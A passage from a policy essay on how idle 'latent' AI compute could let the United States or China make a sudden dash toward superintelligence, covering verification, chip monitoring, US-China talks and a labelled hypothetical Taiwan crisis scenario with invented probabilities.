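He thinks governments watch the wrong things, because chips and data centers are poor measures of progress if better algorithms, model designs or uses of data matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials admitted they were surprised. The episode shows that counting chips can mislead a government about how good its rival's models are. It is weaker evidence that a country could win a dash with few chips, since R1 was catching up with American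 models that already existed.

Arnold also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before anyone else understood what had happened. Latent compute makes this worse because it removes the construction phase, which would otherwise give a rival months or years of warning.

His third problem is that the work is scattered. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate even though many publish their models. But a dash might be easier to detect, because a government in a hurry would probably gather the best researchers and chips into one project, and their disappearance from ordinary work would be a clue.

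The last problem is that spying can cause a crisis. A government that finds an intruder in its developers' networks can't easily tell whether the intruder is measuring progress, stealing a model or preparing sabotage. It will tighten security and may spread false information to make its progress look slower, which leaves its rival knowing less than before. Arnold does not reject MAIM, and recommends that governments track more indicators and agree on clear thresholds for action. Tracking more indicators would help with the first problem but require more spying.

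### The dead zone

Inspectors could openly gather some of the information that spies collect, but states would probably refuse to let them, for reasons Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Arms control works best when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and the technology is somewhat separate from the rest of the economy and armed forces. Outsiders can then spot cheating, and inspectors learn little about anything else. For instance, an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks.

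AI's civilian and military uses look nearly identical, so inspectors would need to examine algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. Such inspections would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

They therefore propose keeping military AI recognizable instead of limiting AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would do this, for example by requiring military AI to carry digital watermarks or run on distinct hardware. Their precedent is long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground. Companies might join the cartel to sell to governments or to avoid losing access to markets.

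This remedy would do little to reveal a dash, because a company could carry one out in civilian data centers with civilian models that need no military watermark. The equivalent for latent compute would make serving customers look different from building new models, perhaps by reserving some sites for serving and giving them network links too slow for large training runs.

Vaynman and Volpe also say a cartel could work only if cheating brings a small and brief advantage and the first state to reach AGI cannot eliminate its adversaries. A government that fears a dash doubts both conditions. Their argument is most persuasive about inspections that look inside models. Counting chips and checking roughly how their owners use them would reveal less, so states might accept it more readily.

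### Ambiguity or speed

If inspection is this difficult, the years when nobody knows who is ahead could be the most dangerous, as Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection. She compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer a fast and fairly open advance, in which governments could see test results and the scale of one another's training runs. Once AGI arrived, it might help leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

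Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. Companies in a race cut corners on safety. He notes that outside testers often get only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. States also need time to adapt to a new technology. The Cold War became fairly stable only after long work on strategy and diplomacy, but AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might strike on incomplete evidence.

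They disagree about how much a faster race raises the yearly risk of war. As a rough calculation, if each year of ambiguity carries a 2 percent chance of war, ten years carry about 18 percent. A faster race that shortens this period to three years is safer overall only if the yearly risk stays below about 6.5 percent, so Kreps is right if speed raises the yearly risk less than about threefold.

Kreps's argument seems to depend more on openness than on speed. A slow, open advance would provide much of the reassurance she wants with fewer of the dangers that Brundage fears, but a dash would probably be fast and secret. She acknowledges that a state revealing its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't, but suggests that governments could show restraint through measures such as tracking compute and energy use. The results from Kimpson and colleagues suggest that energy use would prove little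 unless inspectors had other evidence.

### What monitoring chips could add

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one of the most detailed plans for monitoring compute. They work at MIRI and want to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think it could cause human extinction. A government that didn't want a halt could still use many of their methods to get warning of a dash.

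The agreement would require countries to place every group of connected chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data center. They would then check the chips' use with cameras, measurements of power and data traffic, and reruns of declared work. They could also require slow links between chips, which allow inference but hinder training. If inspectors still could not verify what some chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

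Under the agreement, no country could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, a ten-thousandth of the number in the breakout examples. A country that wanted to dash at its declared sites would first have to expel the inspectors or defeat their equipment, and its rivals might know within a day. The dash would also take longer, because the country would start from older models and the agreement could limit the production of new chips.

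In the breakout example, earlier warning would help China sabotage an American dash more than it would help China match it. China notices the 41-day dash after 30 days and finishes its own on day 320. If it noticed after one day, it would finish on day 291, still more than eight months late, but it would have 40 days for sabotage instead of 11. Earlier warning would help much more with matching if the two countries had equal reserves. The leader's head start would then be only the time its rival takes to respond, so noticing on the first day would nearly eliminate it.

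Inspectors could also make false alarms rarer, which could lower the risk of attack in one way and raise it in another. If they cut the rate in the earlier example from 5 percent of years to 1 percent, about 10 false alarms would occur in 1,000 years instead of 49. But about 65 percent of reports of a dash would then be correct, so a government that had ignored the less reliable reports might act on these. The agreement therefore needs a way for a country to answer an accusation quickly. Scher and colleagues include inspections at short notice and a process for settling disputes.

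Scher and colleagues' agreement would leave latent compute in place so that people can keep benefiting from today's AI. They acknowledge that a dash might take a decade or more to prepare if countries instead dismantled their chips and the industry that makes them. Like Japan, a country under the agreement would have a capability that everyone knows about, and inspectors could report that the country wasn't using it.

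### What would stay hidden

Improvements in algorithms would make hidden chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a dash that would take the secret site with 100,000 chips almost eight years today would take about three and a half months if it started three years from now. This is why they also want to restrict research, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

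Scher lists 28 ways to monitor or discourage such research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and AI systems that review a company's code. It helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can probably advance the frontier. These methods should work fairly well on known companies, but a secret government project could choose loyal staff and keep them away from interviewers.

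Inference is another gap in verification. Scher and colleagues think it would be much easier for inspectors to confirm that nobody is training a large new model than to confirm that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because the models of the time did not seem able to contribute much to such research. It matters more now because, as of 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

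The tools are also immature. Scher and colleagues expect reliable monitoring built into the chips to take two to five years to develop, so people would have to inspect the sites until then. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record the data entering and leaving a declared cluster, as evidence of how its owner used it. The method does not address undeclared chips. For those, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites, but warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters.

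### Proving a negative

No inspection can prove that a country isn't dashing, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political rather than scientific judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

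A dash inside a busy data center, like an underground nuclear test, is hard to detect from outside. Negotiators might therefore limit what satellites can check, such as the number of large sites, but not how the chips are used.

But monitoring can help even if some doubt remains. Suppose inspectors could account for all but 6 percent of American compute, the lowest figure that Kimpson and colleagues reached in their tests on a single type of chip. In 2025, the missing 6 percent would have been about 840,000 H100-equivalents, which would take more than 11 months to complete a run that half the stock could finish in 41 days. The United States would have to choose between a fast dash that China would notice and a slow one that might be leaked before it finished.

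Daley considers a more modest bargain than a halt, in which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let a joint body check the records, but could otherwise develop AI as it liked. This is close to what matched deterrence needs, because neither side has to stop and each learns when the other speeds up. The bargain is most plausible if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent, since a leader that expected this would give up part of its advantage by joining.

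Unequal reserves make the bargain harder to reach. The United States could match a Chinese dash even if it noticed months late, so it has little need for warning. China needs warning more, but could not match an American dash in time even if it noticed immediately. China would mainly use the warning to begin sabotage, which gives the United States a reason to refuse the bargain.

Better technology won't necessarily make agreement easier. Daley argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. AI that is better at analyzing inspection records will catch more cheating but also infer more secrets from them. The inspected country will then want to share less, which leaves more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

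In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A government could use the incident channel to ask why a rival's data centers had suddenly stopped serving customers, but without inspectors or shared records, it would have little reason to believe a reassuring answer.

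## How latent compute would change a crisis between the United States and China

In a crisis, the United States and China would each ask what the other could gain by moving first. That depends on whether their compute reserves are equal, which would let the slower side respond in time, and on whether those reserves could survive an attack.

| Reserves of compute | Tempted to dash | Tempted to attack | Able to wait |
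|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and survivable | Neither, unless a very short lead is decisive | Neither | Both |
| Equal and vulnerable | Either, if it expects to lose its data centers | Either, because a short delay could decide the race | Both, until one suspects a dash |
| Unequal and survivable | The stronger | The weaker, with little hope of success | The stronger, and the weaker for lack of a better choice |
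| Unequal and vulnerable | The stronger, before the weaker can stop it | The weaker, as early as possible | The stronger, if it doesn't expect an attack |

If China had as many chips as the United States, either country could finish the training run from the earlier breakout examples in 41 days. A country that took 30 days to notice and respond would finish 30 days behind. That lead is probably too short to exploit, so neither side would gain much by breaking out first. But if data centers are easy to disable, sabotage that delays the leader by five weeks would put the follower ahead. Equal reserves could then make a crisis worse, because one successful attack might decide who wins.

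With the AI compute each country actually had in 2025, an American dash would finish about nine months before China's response. If the United States needed six months to turn superintelligence into a decisive advantage, China would have to delay the dash by more than three months. It probably couldn't do this if American data centers were resilient, so it might seek leverage elsewhere, such as by pressuring Taiwan. If the data centers were vulnerable, China would have a strong reason to sabotage them, and the United States would have a reason to finish the dash before China could act.

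The two countries are closest to the third row of the table when measured in chips. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and neither side could permanently destroy the other's. They look more equal in the quality of their models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between their best models at two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. A dash would depend more on chips than ordinary research does, so the gap in chips is probably the better guide to a crisis.

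China's reserve is also easier to cripple, since China would struggle to replace lost chips during a war. The United States could therefore do more damage by attacking, but it has less need to attack, because it could still match a Chinese dash that it noticed months late.

### How each side sees the race

In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS divides the competition into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is about to achieve it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. The two countries now seem to be in the first phase, with much of their compute serving customers. In a dash, one country would shift that compute to developing AGI and try to get through the second phase before its rival could react.

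When one country is on the verge of building AGI, the other has a reason not to attack if it holds a large compute reserve, because it can still hope to catch up. Once the first country has AGI, the other's reserve is the main threat to its monopoly, and Burdette and Demelash's findings suggest that this is when the reserve is in most danger.

Stokes warns that the phases may blur if AGI doesn't arrive at one visible moment. The two governments could then disagree about which phase they were in. American officials might think their companies were doing ordinary research while Chinese officials thought the United States was about to reach AGI.

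The effect of latent compute on a crisis also depends heavily on whether China is trying to build AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

Other analysts are more definite, but they disagree about how much Beijing prioritizes AGI. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues in *China's AI Strategy* that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI through the economy than about pursuing AGI. Its evidence includes a Politburo study session at which Xi Jinping called for an "application-oriented" approach. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces the government's interest in general AI to a 2017 plan and argues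 that Beijing is combining the pursuit of AGI with widespread adoption in a single state-directed project.

If AEI is right, Chinese leaders may be slow to interpret American behavior as a dash. That makes a false alarm less likely, but it would also leave them less prepared to respond to a real dash. If Jamestown is right, the United States will find it harder to treat any large Chinese data center as merely commercial, since the same project would also serve military purposes.

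China is already building a national network that pools computing power and sends work to data centers with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in *Forum: Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that the government wants to keep expanding it. The network is meant to get more out of scarce chips while American export controls last, but it would also help Beijing mobilize. A system that can move customers' work onto idle chips could clear the best data centers for a dash. American analysts could watch the network grow for years without learning whether anyone intended to use it that way.

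### The argument over strikes

Stokes's work became controversial in September 2026 because of what he wrote about attacking Chinese data centers. His executive summary, which doesn't mention strikes, recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out what might lead them to block a Chinese AGI project, and how. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress.

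Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages from Stokes's study on what a "laggard state" might do once its rival had AGI. It could sabotage the rival's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also observes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." But he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

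At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The Chinese news site Guancha reported this in *“Utterly Reckless”* (2026) and added that his options included preventive strikes before China had AGI. He was therefore proposing that the government study strikes. That stops short of recommending them, but it goes further than his summary suggests.

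As long as chips decide the race, the country with more of them has little reason to strike. Stokes worries about a case where they don't, because China makes a surprise breakthrough and reaches AGI first. But a breakthrough that let China win with few chips would also let it use smaller sites, which are easier to hide and replace. Bombing China's large data centers might then limit how many copies of the AGI it could run, but not stop it from having one. The case for strikes is strongest if the breakthrough still needs a few enormous sites and the United States is too far behind to catch up, even with several times as much compute.

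Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist *Global Times*, replied in *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centers, China Should Hit Back at Its Homeland* (2026), stressing that he was writing as a private citizen. He wants China to treat a US strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and to retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific. He also wants it to hit targets in the United States itself, and suggests using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. In addition, he wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

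The proposal to strike with a conventional intercontinental missile is especially dangerous because American officers watching the missile approach could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear. For the half hour or so before the missile landed, a strike that Hu intends as proportionate might look like the start of a nuclear war.

Guancha was calmer and noted that a think tank's report is not American policy. Hu thinks Stokes represents a group that would do anything to preserve American dominance, and points out that people like him move in and out of government. Neither reaction reveals what Chinese leaders think, but they show how headlines about a proposed exercise can persuade influential people in a rival country that its data centers are already targets. A government that believed this would have reason to harden its data centers or plan to use them early.

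### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Both countries rely on them, and much of China's compute consists of Nvidia chips that it imported or smuggled in. A war over the island would probably stop production and might destroy the factories. Even if China captured the factories intact, it could not keep them running without a constant supply of parts, chemicals and expertise from companies in the United States, Japan and Europe.

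This shared dependence gives both countries a reason for restraint. At the recent rate of growth, the American stock of about 14 million H100-equivalents would reach 35 million in a year. If that growth stopped, the United States would miss out on 21 million H100-equivalents, about ten times China's entire stock in 2025. China would miss out on far fewer, but its smaller stock makes it less able to absorb the loss.

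China might see the factories as a target because, by the same figures, stopping deliveries for a year would deny the United States more compute than destroying every AI chip it had at the end of 2025. This would mainly keep the American lead in compute from growing, which could appeal to a Chinese government that thought it was about to lose the race. China would still not catch up soon. If it could add a million H100-equivalents a year from its own factories while the American stock stayed the same, closing a gap of 12 million would take 12 years.

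A threat to the chip factories could also lead a government to start a dash sooner. A government that expects no better chips has much less reason to delay a very long training run, though it might still wait for better algorithms. The United States would ordinarily be foolish to start the 14-month run of 10²⁹ operations in the earlier example, but it might do so if it expected years without new chips.

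Moving chip production to the United States would reduce American dependence on Taiwan, though it would take years. China might then think it was losing leverage, and that a confrontation over Taiwan would go better now than later.

### A crisis step by step

The following scenario is hypothetical, and its probabilities are invented.

The Chinese coast guard begins stopping ships bound for Taiwan and calls this customs enforcement. Air freight becomes unreliable, and chip shipments slow. Insurers and investors begin to act as if war is possible.

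In the second week, the US government takes control of a tenth of the country's AI chips, about 1.4 million H100-equivalents based on 2025 figures. It plans to use them to analyze satellite images, find flaws in its own networks and plan the movement of supplies. None of these uses is a dash for a decisive AI advantage. The government doesn't announce how many chips it has taken, to avoid revealing how much of its intelligence work depends on AI.

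Chinese officials notice that American AI services have become slower and more expensive. They can see that the large data centers are still drawing power, but not what the chips are doing. They also can't tell whether the US government has taken a tenth of the chips or half. A run of 10²⁸ operations would take about seven months with a tenth of the chips but 41 days with half, and two weeks of that time may already have passed.

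Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the United States will dash during the crisis, and then sees chips leave commercial work. It expects to see this in 90 percent of dashes, but also in 60 percent of serious crises without one, since any sensible government would take precautions. The evidence therefore raises its estimate only to about 7 percent. The same evidence would be much more alarming in a calm year. If the chance of a dash began at 2 percent, and chips left commercial work in only 1 percent of years without one, the estimate would rise to about 65 percent.

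A crisis therefore makes a dash more plausible, but it also offers an innocent explanation for most signs of one. A careful analyst would allow for that explanation, but a frightened official might remember only that the United States was moving chips.

In the third week, the United States stops Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, and several AI companies cancel their researchers' public appearances. A government starting a dash would do both, though the first also makes sense as a sanction and the second as a security measure. If Beijing thinks these steps are four times as likely during a dash as without one, its estimate of the probability that a dash is underway rises from 7 to 24 percent.

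China can now start its own dash, and its national computing network makes this easier. But if the Americans really are using half their chips, China will finish about nine months late, so matching their dash is useful mainly if it is slow. Beijing might begin anyway as a precaution, because starting takes few resources and it can stop later.

American analysts then see Chinese data centers stop serving their customers. They face the same puzzle, but the United States has months to solve it before having to respond. Its best option is probably to keep watching. A president might find this hard to defend during a blockade, while advisers warned that China had started a race to superintelligence.

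China could also attack, and we can use the earlier model of attack to work out when this would be worthwhile. Suppose a successful American dash would do China 100 units of harm. Using malware might have a 20 percent chance of stopping the dash and do China 4 units of harm, so it is worth trying once Beijing thinks a dash is more than 20 percent likely. Beijing's estimate of 24 percent is above that threshold. A missile attack on the American homeland might have a 50 percent chance of stopping the dash but do China 60 units of harm, so it would not be worthwhile even if Beijing were certain of the dash.

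That changes if Beijing thinks war is coming anyway. If it puts the chance of war at 50 percent, attacking adds only 30 to its expected costs, and a missile strike becomes worthwhile once it is more than 60 percent sure of a dash. If it puts the chance of war at 90 percent, that threshold falls to 12 percent, half its present estimate of the chance of a dash. Losing hope of avoiding a war over Taiwan could therefore be enough to make Beijing attack, even if it learned nothing new about American compute.

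China could use malware to stop the United States from rapidly putting its latent compute to use. American engineers who found the malware in a data center would know that the same chips were helping the armed forces prepare to defend Taiwan, so they could reasonably mistake it for the opening move of an invasion. The United States might then put its forces on higher alert, which would make China more certain that war was coming.

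The most dangerous feature of latent compute in this scenario is therefore that it has ordinary military uses. If the chips were useful only for building superintelligence, the American government would have left them with their customers, and the Chinese government would have had much less to misread.

### How nuclear weapons limit both sides

Nuclear weapons make an open attack on either homeland extremely dangerous, which is why the harm from one is so high in the example. They also reduce the loss from finishing second. If James Fearon is right that even superintelligence could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, China could still deter an invasion or a nuclear attack after losing the race. Its leaders could decide that a nine-month delay was tolerable.

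Chinese leaders might not feel so safe, because China has a smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States and could lose fewer weapons before it was unable to retaliate. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from what leaders believe. The distinction matters here because AI may not make a first strike possible, but a government that fears one may still act to prevent it. Larger and better-protected Chinese forces would reduce this fear, though the United States would see them as a threat.

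Nuclear weapons do less to prevent covert sabotage than open attack, and they would not settle who controls Taiwan. A country confident that its homeland was safe could still try to delay its rival's AI because that AI could help the rival in a fight over the island.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller describes three ways for a country to avert an attack on its AI development. It can protect its data centers so that an attack is likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival something that makes leaving the data centers alone more attractive.

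Better security would help most in the Taiwan scenario. If it halved the malware's chance of success to 10 percent, the threshold for using the malware would double to 40 percent, and Beijing's estimate would no longer reach it. The United States would have to make these improvements before the crisis, because hurried work on data centers during a blockade would look like part of a dash.

Hu's article takes the second approach. Threats like his are fairly believable as a response to bombs or missiles, because the victim would know who fired them and want to hit back. As Mueller points out, they work poorly against covert sabotage, assassination or malware. These are the attacks that a nuclear-armed rival is most likely to try.

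Reassurance can include openness about what a country is doing, or agreements to share technology. Of the three, only reassurance directly reduces the suspicion that a dash is under way. The talks between the United States and China are an early attempt at reassurance, although they have so far addressed other dangers.

The first round of AI talks between the two countries, under President Biden, went badly. The American delegation brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, but China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

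Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterward spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue. Terrorists' use of AI is a good subject for a first conversation because both governments fear it, but an agreement about it would not help either government tell whether the other was dashing.

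Quartz (2026) reported that by July Bessent was due to lead the American side and China wanted technical rather than political talks. China had taken nearly the opposite approach in the first round, and the change might make compute easier to discuss. The September summit in Washington produced the incident channel and the plan for a November dialogue. The two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The new term is not evidence that either government now expects superintelligence in the sense that strategists fear. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments".

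Chinese opinion on the talks varies. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that safety is one of the few areas where the two countries can still cooperate. The columnist Chen Xia, quoted in an Asia Times article on the September talks, expected only "toothless" clauses on risk, because the United States would not concede what China really wants, such as access to technology and looser export controls.

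Chen is probably right about the export controls. The Carnegie essay argues that the United States should refuse any deal that trades chips for promises on safety, and Stokes wants no American technology to help Chinese AI. As long as export controls keep China from matching an American dash, the United States can offer reassurance only about how it uses its own chips.

The incident channel could help with this even without inspectors. In the Taiwan scenario, the United States could have used it in the second week to say that it was taking a tenth of its chips for defense and would take no more without notice. China could partly check this by watching how well American AI services were running, although it could not see the chips that companies already used for research. Suppose the announcement was true about the amount but false about the purpose, and China started its own run the same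 day with half its chips. China would finish less than three months behind the United States, compared with nine months if the United States had secretly taken half of the American chips.
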